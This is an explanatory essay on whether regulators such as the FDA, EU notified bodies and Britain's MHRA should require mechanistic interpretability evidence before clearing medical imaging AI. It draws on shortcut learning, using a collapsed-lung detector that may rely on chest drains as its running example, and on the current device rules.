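# Should regulators require mechanistic explanations before clearing high-stakes vision systems?

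## What would a regulator be asking for if it required a mechanistic explanation?

A vision system is software that takes images or video and outputs a finding, a score or an action. Hospitals use such systems to look for disease on scans, and manufacturers are building them into aircraft and cars. Where a mistake could injure someone, the maker must usually satisfy a regulator before selling the product. The maker does this largely by testing the system on cases where experts already know the right answer and counting how often the system agrees with them.

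If a regulator required a mechanistic explanation, the maker would also have to show which features and computations inside the model produce its outputs. The maker would need to support that account with experiments that alter the model's internal parts and record what changes. Test scores do not contain this information, and the software's code does not contain it in any readable form.

### How an image model gets its rule

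Most current vision systems use deep learning, in which engineers supply examples instead of rules. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng et al., 2016) describes how a model was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The examples were 128,175 photographs of retinas, each graded at least three times by eye doctors or senior trainees. The model was a neural network, a mathematical function that turns the brightness of the pixels into a grade using about 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest form of training, the parameters begin as random numbers. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the function's grade with the doctors' grade, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next photograph, going through the whole collection many times.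 Gulshan and colleagues instead started with a network that had already learned to sort pictures of everyday objects.

No one writes down a rule for the network to follow. The doctors supplied grades, but they didn't define the small haemorrhages and bulging vessels they look for. Training produces 22 million numbers, all of which can be inspected, though hardly any are meaningful alone. Gulshan and colleagues thought the network had probably learned to recognise the usual lesions, but that it might also be using features doctors ignore or have never noticed.

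This procedure does not favour a medically sensible pattern over an accidental one that predicts the grade equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the resulting problem its standard description. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For example, a model may seem to recognise cows but fail when the cow stands on a beach, because it had learned to detect grass. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue itself, here the grass, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the system should detect.

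In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source could have distinguished between these rules.

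Medical images offer many such cues, including scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, image borders and background textures (*Beyond Classification*, 2026). Often the cue comes from a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis. For example, doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is good evidence that the patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung. A model that detects drains can therefore score well on old hospital records but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

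### Clearance and the tests behind it

Clearance, in the general sense, means a regulator's permission to market a system, though the legal terms vary. *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two routes for medical devices. The FDA gives 510(k) clearance to a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. In Europe, medical devices carry a CE mark, and aviation authorities use the term certification.

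Performance testing measures how often a system is right on a set of cases, without examining how it works inside. For a diagnostic model, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag. Subgroup testing reports these measures separately for groups of patients, forms of disease or types of equipment. External validation is performance testing on data from sites that contributed nothing to training. The term is ambiguous because engineers also use "validation" for a tuning step during development. The FDA avoids that use in its glossary of digital health terms, and *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) prefers "external testing".

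The retinopathy model went through all of these tests. At a cutoff suited to screening, it reached a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on 9,963 fresh images from the American screening network that had also supplied training data. On 1,748 images from three French hospitals, the figures were 96.1% and 93.9%. Results were very similar for patients with and without dilated pupils. Gulshan and colleagues had also used images from hundreds of clinics and a range of cameras to lower the risk that the model was exploiting quirks in how people took the pictures. They still reported that they did not know exactly which features it used. Much of the dispute over mechanistic explanations is about whether that matters when results are this good.

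### Four things that people call an explanation

"Explanation" has four meanings in this debate, and a proposed rule can sound trivial or impossible depending on which one the listener has in mind. To compare them, suppose a company wants to sell software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a reviewer suspects it is detecting chest drains instead.

The company could describe the software's design and data, including the type of network, the source of the X-rays, the results of its studies and the known gaps. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles issued in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts, mostly covers this kind of information. The principles also cover a model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, but makers need to share this only "when available", and the document describes good practice rather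 than law. A careful description might show that most of the positive X-rays in the training set contained a drain, but it could not show whether the model used the drains to reach its outputs.

A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the parts of one image that most influenced the output. On a given X-ray it might mark the drain, which would be a useful warning, or a patch of chest containing both the drain and the collapsed lung, which would leave unclear which of them the network used. Even when the location is clear, the map doesn't show how the network used what it found there. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a husky photograph for which the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining the label "transverse flute".

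A mechanistic explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The basic unit is the feature, an interpretable property that the network encodes internally. One well-studied feature in vision models responds to curves. Features and the connections between them form circuits, the smallest parts of a network that carry out a given task. Researchers can observe these parts while the model runs, or alter one to see how the output changes. Only the second method tests cause and effect. The company might find a feature that responds to drains, switch it off, and measure how far the model's score drops on X-rays that show a drain. A large drop would confirm the reviewer's suspicion. No drop would be weaker evidence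 that the model doesn't rely on drains, since the network might encode them elsewhere too.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split a chest X-ray model's internal activity into 12,288 features. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They then had a language model judge which of these marked a tube or some other cue that is not itself evidence of the disease, without giving it labels showing which X-rays contained a drain. These steps only observe the model. The researchers then intervened by using the suspect features to change how much the classifier relied on them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, makes a similar distinction, stating that the value of internal findings as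 governance evidence depends on validating the features, testing causes, and showing that the methods work on other models and in other settings.

The scope of the required explanation matters as much as its type. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most current research explains only fragments of what a network does, so a regulator that wanted a complete account of a large model would be asking for more than the field has delivered. Asking a company to show whether its model's output depends on drains is a much narrower request, but someone must first think to check for them.

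The company could also start again with an inherently interpretable model, one whose reasoning steps people can read directly. Such a model might reach its finding by comparing the X-ray with stored cases and show which ones it matched. Rudin prefers this route because a separate explanation of an opaque model can never match the original perfectly; otherwise the original would be unnecessary. She mainly criticizes building a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. Her criticism applies less to mechanistic explanations, which make claims about the original model's own parts that experiments can refute, but they also leave things out. Rudin would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that such a rule would probably keep opaque models out of these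 uses almost entirely.

The requirement discussed here is for mechanistic explanations, meaning accounts of a model's internals that somebody has tested by intervention. Other meanings keep coming up, partly because official language doesn't clearly separate them. The FDA's glossary defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", but its examples include free-text explanations, saliency maps, scores for the influence of each input, and similar cases from the data, none of which has to describe a mechanism inside the model. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to let users interpret the outputs but, as Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) point out, gives little technical guidance on how. Secondary literature adds to the confusion. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, says the FDA requires certain surgical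 tools to "be explainable", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own "when available".

Anyone weighing the requirement also has to compare it with the alternatives. Descriptions and heatmaps address the same worry about hidden shortcuts, and a readable model would remove much of the need for a mechanistic explanation. Technical guarantees can cause confusion too. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), which presents a research model for a diagnostic task, warns that people could mistake the model's certified output for a clinically validated explanation.

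### Who the explanation is for

According to *Explanation for Whom*, a 2026 conference paper, a developer and a regulator can study the same plot of input influences and disagree about whether it explains anything. They may be asking different questions. A radiologist reading an X-ray wants to know whether to believe the output for that patient, while a reviewer at a regulator has to judge whether the product will be reliable across thousands of people and in hospitals where its maker has not tested it.

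*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) classes the radiologist as an operator, who knows the subject deeply, has little technical knowledge and must make a decision. It classes auditors and compliance officers as validators, who have moderate knowledge of both kinds and assess fairness, robustness and compliance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes this division in its guidance on machine learning. It treats "operational explainability", for the people using a system, as a matter of human factors, and explainability for development and after-the-fact analysis as a matter of assurance.

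An explanation that satisfies the operator may not help the reviewer. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, a 2025 study, found that clinicians preferred outputs that made sense in their working context to full transparency about the algorithm. The researchers added that regulators should not base their standards on clinical usability alone. A mechanistic explanation is mainly for reviewers, so evidence that doctors ignore explanations or trust them too readily is a strong argument against showing heatmaps to radiologists but a much weaker one against including intervention experiments in a regulator's file.

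### When the stakes are high, and how strong a rule could be

Rudin applies "high-stakes" to uses that "deeply impact human lives". Regulators use narrower categories. The FDA's highest risk class covers devices for which lighter controls would not give enough assurance and which sustain life, matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A product outside that class can still be high-stakes in the ordinary sense. If a retinal screening tool misses disease, for example, a patient can lose their sight whatever the tool's legal category. The stakes also depend heavily on whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. The FDA's glossary places products on a spectrum from assistive, such as software that points a radiologist to a possible abnormality, to autonomous, such as software that reports normal X-rays with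 no radiologist involved.

A rule for high-stakes vision systems could be weak, moderate or strong. The weakest, a disclosure rule, would require makers to tell the regulator what interpretability evidence they have, or that they have none. A conditional rule would let reviewers demand a mechanistic explanation in some cases, for instance when they have reason to suspect that a system relies on a shortcut and the test data cannot rule it out. The strongest rule would require a mechanistic explanation before any such system could be cleared.

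## What must a maker of imaging AI show the US regulator?

The evidence a maker must give the FDA depends on how risky the product is and whether a similar one is already on sale. US law sorts medical devices into three classes, with class III for the highest risk. Class I devices, such as the hardware that stores medical images, must meet only the general duties that apply to every device. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are FDA rules on evidence and labelling for one type of product. Sections 892.2055 to 892.2090 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations cover five types of software that analyse radiology images, all in class II.

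### Three routes to market

Most class II products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that its product is substantially equivalent. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

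Two products can pass this comparison even if they work quite differently. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, confirms that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if the intended use matches and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A reviewer might argue that a network's opacity is itself a different question, but the draft doesn't say so.

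A product of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route. The maker has to show that controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and later makers can use the first product as a predicate. De Novo is the easiest place for the US system to start requiring interpretability evidence, because the controls written for the first product also bind those that follow. Plans to monitor performance after sale can become requirements this way. The FDA says it generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k), but it may decide that a new device type needs one and make it a special control.

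The published code can lag well behind these decisions. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a final order on software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The classification first applied in December 2023, but the order did not enter the Federal Register until November 30, 2026. The order's special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

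Premarket approval, the route for class III, involves no predicate. The FDA can attach conditions to its approval.

On all three routes, an FDA reviewer can question the maker before the product goes on sale. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k). The exemption would have removed premarket review for those products, and with it the chance to ask for an explanation before sale.

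### What the radiology rules require

Each of the five rules requires a description of the algorithm, test results, software documentation and a detailed label. The rules differ mainly in what the tests have to show. The table is based on *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

| Section | What the software does | What the tests must show |
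|---|---|---|
| 892.2055 | Measures or outlines structures in an image, with a plan for future updates | The algorithms work as intended on objective measures of accuracy or error |
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Readers do better with the software; the maker also reports how it does alone |
| 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Readers do better with the software; the maker also reports how it does alone |
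| 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians review urgent scans sooner |
| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings | Readers detect or diagnose better with the software; the maker also reports how it does alone |

Section 892.2055 is the newest of the five and entered the code in June 2026. Sections 892.2060, 892.2070 and 892.2080 date from January 2020.

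The first clause of each rule requires a description of the algorithm's inputs and outputs, "each major component or block", and its limitations. The rules for triage software and for combined detection and diagnosis also require an account of how the algorithm affects clinical practice or patient care. The first clause comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the software works. For the collapsed-lung detector, the maker could draw a diagram with one block that resizes the X-ray, one for the neural network, and one that compares the network's score with a threshold. The diagram would not show whether the network had learned to detect collapsed lungs or chest drains.

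None of the five rules requires a maker to alter a network's internal parts and record what changes. A learned feature is arguably also a "component", but that term appears in a list with inputs, outputs and limitations, which all describe the software's design. The definition in 892.2060 covers software that characterises lesions "based on features or information extracted from the images", but this wording identifies the type of product and doesn't oblige the maker to say what the features are.

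Only 892.2055 expressly requires a detailed description of the training data, including how people labelled the images and which patient groups, confounders and imaging conditions the data cover. The other four rules mainly cover test data.

The testing clauses rely on two kinds of study. A standalone test compares the software's output with the correct answer. A reader study compares how well clinicians interpret images with and without the software. For combined detection and diagnosis software, the readers must match the intended users in training, certification and experience. If such software marks a location, it must also pass tests of whether the location is correct. A location test gives some protection against shortcuts, since a mark on a drain at the edge of the chest would count as an error. It gives less protection when the drain and the collapsed lung are close together.

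All five rules also require enough test cases from "important cohorts", including subsets "defined by clinically relevant confounders". This clause deals with shortcuts most directly. Suppose a test set contains 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 180 of them with a drain. The software flags all 180, but only 8 of the 20 without a drain. Its sensitivity is 94% overall, but only 40% for patients without a drain. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval around that 40% runs from about 19% to 64%. The clause sets no minimum number of cases, but it requires enough for the maker to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each subset. A maker that followed it properly would find the problem without examining the model's internal workings.

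However, this requires someone to put drains on the list. The rules give categories of subsets, such as other diseases the patient has and how the image was taken, but leave the maker and the reviewer to identify the particular confounders. Examining the model's internals might reveal a cue that neither had considered, which the maker could then test in the ordinary way.

The labelling clauses require the maker to give buyers the same information. The label must describe when the software may fail, such as on poor-quality images or for certain groups of patients, and must summarise results broken down by relevant confounders. It doesn't have to explain why the software fails then.

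Section 892.2055 also covers software that its maker expects to change. A predetermined change control plan describes the modifications the maker intends to make and how it will test them, so that the maker can update the product without a new submission each time. The maker must assess the risks of the planned changes, and the label must carry a version history. Such plans would complicate any requirement for a mechanistic explanation. Retraining alters a network's parameters, so an explanation of the version the FDA reviewed may not fit the version in use a year later. The current rule deals with this by requiring new performance evidence for each modification.

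### Why so many products offer no explanation

Triage software, under 892.2080, brings urgent scans to a clinician's attention sooner. By definition, it may not mark, highlight or otherwise point to a particular place in the scan. This restriction separates it from software that points to abnormalities, which must satisfy a different rule with different tests. Triage software also can't remove a case from the reading queue, and the usual order of work remains the default.

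The regulation therefore discourages makers of this type of software from offering the most familiar form of explanation, a heatmap laid over the scan to show the radiologist why the software raised an alert. Adding one would probably take the product outside the definition.

That helps explain the findings of *The Clinician-AI Interface* (McNamara and colleagues, 2024), which covered 104 FDA-cleared products for interpreting medical images. Of these, 59% were for triage. The most common type of explanation was "none", and no product offered a counterfactual explanation, which would show how an image would have to differ for the output to change. The count leaves out products cleared since 2024 and covers only what products show clinicians. The definition of triage software doesn't stop a maker from giving the FDA heatmaps or the results of experiments on the model's internals.

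### What the draft guidance adds

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes the problem more fully than the regulations do. The FDA writes that AI devices can be hard for users to understand because many models are opaque and rely on "data correlations that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It gives the example of skin photographs that show a ruler beside the melanomas, where a model can learn this irrelevant cue and still seem accurate. It also warns that models can learn features specific to one scanner or clinic.

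According to the draft, testing may miss such errors if the test images share the confounder, and the errors are harder to detect in complex models because people may be unable to understand the variables these models use.

The FDA says test images should generally come from different sites than the training images, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also says makers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment and other relevant confounders. But unless a maker claims a particular level of performance for a subgroup, the study needs only a reasonable number of people from that subgroup, not enough to support a firm statistical conclusion. A model's weakness in a small subgroup could therefore appear in the submission as a low figure with a wide margin of error, which a reviewer may find hard to act on.

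The FDA says makers should clearly explain how they collected, labelled, stored and used their data, because in an AI device "the model is part of the mechanism of action". That phrase could be read as a call for a mechanistic explanation, but the FDA uses it to justify an explanation of the data. Examining the data is a reasonable way to look for the causes of a shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether the model learned one.

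The draft's more technical section on the model recommends that makers describe the architecture, the features and how they selected them, the parameters, the training method and how they set any thresholds. The description should allow "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". That standard is demanding, but a practitioner could follow the description exactly, train a second network that also detects drains, and still not understand how either network works.

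"Features" is the word in that list most likely to mislead. In many older systems, engineers choose the features, such as a nodule's diameter or the roughness of its edge, so a maker can easily list them. A deep network forms its own features during training, and the draft doesn't specify whether makers should try to identify them. Its recommendation to describe "the feature selection process" fits the older systems better. A reviewer would also learn almost nothing from the parameters about what the network detects.

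The FDA recommends some tests of how a system behaves, as well as measures of its accuracy. It notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small rotations, changes of light or random noise, and suggests that makers consider such factors when they study how consistent the outputs are. Some products also filter out poor images before making a diagnosis. If a filter rejects the difficult cases, the accuracy on the remaining images will look better than it should. The draft recommends checking how many images the filter rejects, then recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong. Like a mechanistic explanation, these checks address specific ways in which a good score could be misleading, but they change the images or the scoring and don't examine the inside of the network.

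The draft mentions explainability tools by name only in a short passage of an appendix about communicating with users. The FDA says these tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but could also "significantly mislead users" if the maker hasn't designed and tested them well for the people who will use them. Makers should therefore validate any explanation they display. The draft doesn't recommend that every product include one, and it considers how explanations affect the radiologist using the product, not whether they help a reviewer decide if the model is sound.

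### Does the FDA now mandate explainability?

The regulations and guidance don't support the claim in some trade coverage that the FDA requires a mechanistic explanation. None of the five radiology rules contains such a requirement. The 2024 transparency principles, which are not law, recommend providing a model's logic only "when available". The 2025 draft guidance states on its first page that it doesn't bind the FDA or the public, even once final, and that makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

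The draft still wasn't final in the autumn of 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as a second priority. The agency then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The FDA gave itself the following 12 months to finalise it.

Some of the confusion may come from the word "explanation", which appears throughout the draft. The FDA wants the maker to explain how the device uses AI to achieve its purpose, what the output means, and how the maker chose its thresholds. A maker could explain all of this without knowing what the network had learned. The draft also treats a user's failure to understand the logic behind an output as a risk for the maker to manage, but clearer labelling or a better screen may be enough.

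The FDA notes that the necessary information varies from one device to another, and that it may request anything further it needs to evaluate a submission. A reviewer who suspected that a product relied on chest drains could presumably ask the maker to rule this out, and the maker could answer with experiments on the model's internals. The US system may therefore already permit something like a conditional rule, applied case by case, but it has no published statement of when reviewers should ask for such evidence or what would count as a good answer.

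### What the FDA sees and what it publishes

Outsiders can't easily tell how often reviewers ask such questions, because the public sees only summaries of the files, which the FDA publishes for most of its marketing decisions. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain the basis for finding the product substantially equivalent, but makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

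Under the draft, makers would publish more in their public summaries. The FDA recommends that they state that the device uses AI, name the class of model, describe the training and test data, and explain how they kept the two separate. It suggests a model card, a short standard description of a model's uses, performance and limits. The fuller account of the architecture, features and parameters would stay in the confidential file.

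A public summary that doesn't mention interpretability evidence is weak proof that the maker had none. A disclosure rule could settle the question by requiring one more line in the summary, on whether the maker examined the model's internals and, if so, by what method. The maker wouldn't have to publish the model or the details of the experiments.

### Generative AI and foundation models

The FDA has also begun to consider products that generate text or images, such as software that drafts a radiology report, and it released a discussion paper on them in August 2026. According to the FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and doesn't express the agency's expectations about evidence. It therefore doesn't create a new explainability requirement.

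The paper does show which questions the agency considers open. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26, on subjects including risk assessment, monitoring after sale and a "competency-based approach" to evaluation before sale. That phrase suggests testing what a system can do more than how it does it. By November 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that their advice varied widely. The questions are still mostly about future products, because no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

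By contrast, a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model received FDA clearance in September 2026. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on a broad collection of data and that others then adapt to particular tasks. It need not generate anything, since a maker can also use it as the base for a detector with a fixed list of findings.

One of the subjects Lenz lists is a "master file" for foundation models. In other areas of device regulation, a supplier can use a master file to give the FDA confidential information about a component, and device makers can then refer to that information without seeing it. This could matter a great deal for mechanistic explanations, because a company that builds on someone else's model may not have the model's parameters, and without them it can't switch off a feature and measure the effect. The supplier could run those experiments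 and file the results, but it might know little about chest drains or the hospitals where the finished product will be used.

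## Do Europe, Britain and China ask for more?

The EU's AI Act contains wording that goes further than anything in the FDA's rules, and a reviewer could read it as a demand for a mechanistic explanation. This wording begins to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028. A maker can probably comply without finding out what its network has learned, although the text is open to interpretation. Britain has discussed interpretability at length without requiring it, and China's regulator mainly asks makers of opaque algorithms for extra testing.

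### How a notified body reviews imaging software

Before selling a medical device in the EU, the maker usually applies to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess devices, rather than to a government agency. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The collapsed-lung detector would therefore need a notified body's certificate before its maker could add the CE mark.

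The notified body audits the company's quality system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products). It also examines the technical file, which includes a risk analysis, software test results and a clinical evaluation. Under European guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, makers should show that the output relates to a real medical condition, that the software computes it accurately, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. As in the US, a detector that relied on chest drains could pass if few of the test patients lacked one. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, has published a standard questionnaire about AI for reviewers, but the questionnaire can't add to the legal requirements.

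The MDR also requires the file to describe the device's principles of operation and its mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". This phrase covers every device, from wound dressings to pacemakers, and the regulation doesn't specify how it applies to a trained model. A reviewer could argue that a neural network's mode of action includes the cues it has learned to use, but a maker could reasonably answer with a description of the software and evidence that it works.

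### When the AI Act reaches medical devices

The AI Act applies alongside the MDR. Most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the Act, according to OpenRegulatory's explainer *MDCG 2025-6* (2026). High-risk status adds duties but doesn't change the device's MDR class. The notified body checks both sets of requirements in a single procedure, and the maker can keep one technical file.

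These duties were due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date and the articles discussed below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

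Many products will avoid the duties for longer, because the Act will cover a device already on the market by 2 August 2028 only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. That deadline could apply to software sold to public hospitals, if they count as public authorities.

Lawmakers also considered a much larger change, moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, but EU institutions must take its requirements into account when they write rules under the sector's own law. The European Parliament proposed the move, and industry associations wanted a single set of rules under the device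 regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the final compromise of May 2026 left the move out. The European Commission had also proposed it in December 2025, in a separate bill to revise the device regulations, so lawmakers may consider it again.

The amended Act also lets the Commission narrow the duties without moving devices to another list. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt measures specifying where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including the articles on technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. But it may not reduce the overall level of protection. The MDR has detailed rules on instructions for use, so an overlap there is easy to show. It would be harder to show that the MDR already ensures that users can interpret an AI system's output, since it has no provision written for that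 purpose.

### What users and patients must be able to understand

Most of the Act's language about interpretation is about the people who use a system. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

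Under Article 14(4)(c), on human oversight, the person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point 2(e) of Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file, the maker must also assess what technical measures deployers need to interpret the output.

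On a narrow reading, the maker of the collapsed-lung detector can meet these duties by explaining what its score means. The instructions could say that the software flags an X-ray when the score passes 0.8, report how often such flags are correct, and warn that the software misses more cases in patients without a drain. A radiologist could then use the output sensibly without knowing anything about the network's features. A heatmap might help, but the Act doesn't name any particular tool.

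On a wide reading, a radiologist can't interpret a positive result correctly without knowing whether it reflects the lung or the drain. The radiologist does need to know this, but a warning based on subgroup tests might be enough. The wide reading is more persuasive when nobody has thought to test for drains, because the instructions will then lack the warning the radiologist most needs.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it will rarely help patients whose doctors use imaging software. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based on systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Most imaging software is high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it under Annex I. There may be exceptions, since Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and the same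 product can fall under both annexes.

Even where Article 86 applies, the person receives the explanation from the deployer after the decision. The explanation must cover the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A hospital could explain that software moved a scan up the queue and that a radiologist then read it and made the diagnosis, without describing anything inside the network.

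### What "general logic" could mean

Point 2(b) of Annex IV provides the best legal argument for requiring a mechanistic explanation. The technical file must set out the system's design specifications, "namely the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It must also cover the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

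The narrow reading starts from the words "design specifications". Engineers specify the architecture and the training procedure, but not the features the network learns. On this reading, the general logic of the detector is that a network of a stated type, trained to match radiologists' labels, turns an X-ray into a score. The maker could write the whole description before training the model. The word "general" supports this reading, and so does the opening of the annex, which requires each item only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

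The wide reading rests on the purpose of the file, which is to let a notified body judge whether the system complies with the law. A description of the training procedure can't show whether the detector relies on drains, so a reviewer could fairly say it omits the system's logic. The phrase about the relevance of parameters supports this argument only weakly, because it may refer to input variables or to settings an engineer chose.

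*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reads Annex IV widely, as a duty to document how the system reaches its decisions. It calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source of such evidence" and also tests whether circuits can supply it. The paper cites point 2(e) for the wide reading, but its quotation stops before the words "by the deployers", which limit the point to what deployers need. Point 2(b) has no such limit and supports the wide reading better.

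The narrow reading is still more likely. The legislators wrote "design specifications" here, but referred to a model's trained parameters elsewhere in the Act when they wanted to give reviewers access to them. It would also be surprising if they had put a duty to reverse-engineer every high-risk network in a subordinate clause of an annex. But no notified body has yet had to apply the passage to a medical device, so no settled practice rules out the wide reading.

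Guidance and standards could settle the matter before the courts do. The EU published its joint guidance on the two laws, *MDCG 2025-6*, in June 2025. It covers human oversight and what GMP Publishing, a publisher of regulatory information, calls "obligations for transparency and explainability". Such guidance doesn't bind makers or courts, and this document predates the 2026 amendments.

Harmonised standards have more legal weight. If a product follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard could therefore let makers satisfy point 2(b) by describing the architecture, training and test results, or it could call for experiments on the model's internals. If the standards bodies fail to produce suitable standards, the Commission can write its own specifications, and a maker that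 departs from them must justify its alternative as equivalent.

### What a suspicious reviewer could demand

A notified body can ask for interpretability evidence without settling the argument over "general logic". Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors. A detector that fails when the drain is absent arguably meets neither requirement. Under Annex VII, a notified body may require the maker to supply further evidence or run further tests so that the body can assess compliance properly. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

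If the test set for the collapsed-lung detector contains too few patients without drains for a reliable result, the notified body could ask for more X-rays of such patients, or for an experiment on the features that respond to drains. The Act doesn't mention such experiments, but its wording doesn't exclude them. This power to ask for more evidence when the test data are inadequate amounts to a conditional rule, with a firmer legal basis than the FDA's general practice of requesting more information.

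The notified body would find it harder to run the experiment itself, because the Act allows access to the trained network only when it is necessary to assess compliance and all other reasonable means have failed. The notified body must give reasons for its request and respect trade secrets. It would normally have to ask for better test data, then for the maker's own experiments, before it could examine the network. This order keeps costs down and protects the maker's intellectual property, but it also means the notified body may see only the internal evidence the maker has produced.

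Notified bodies will need staff who can judge such experiments. Those that already assess medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's requirements for those devices take effect.

### Britain: a project on interpretability, but no requirement

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) planned guidance on AI interpretability under Project Glass Box. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information service, the agency thought existing rules did not properly address human interpretability. The project was meant to examine how people's ability to interpret AI affects a device's safety and effectiveness. In 2025, Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* still described the project as in process, with guidance to come. The MHRA does not appear to have published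 finished guidance under the project's name.

The MHRA held a workshop on explainability in March 2025 as part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators explore problems using real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* states that the findings are not formal policy. Participants thought clinicians need explanations of individual outputs, while regulators benefit more from a "global" explanation of how the model behaves across all its predictions. They also warned that regulators who can't see how an algorithm functions are less able to predict its failures.

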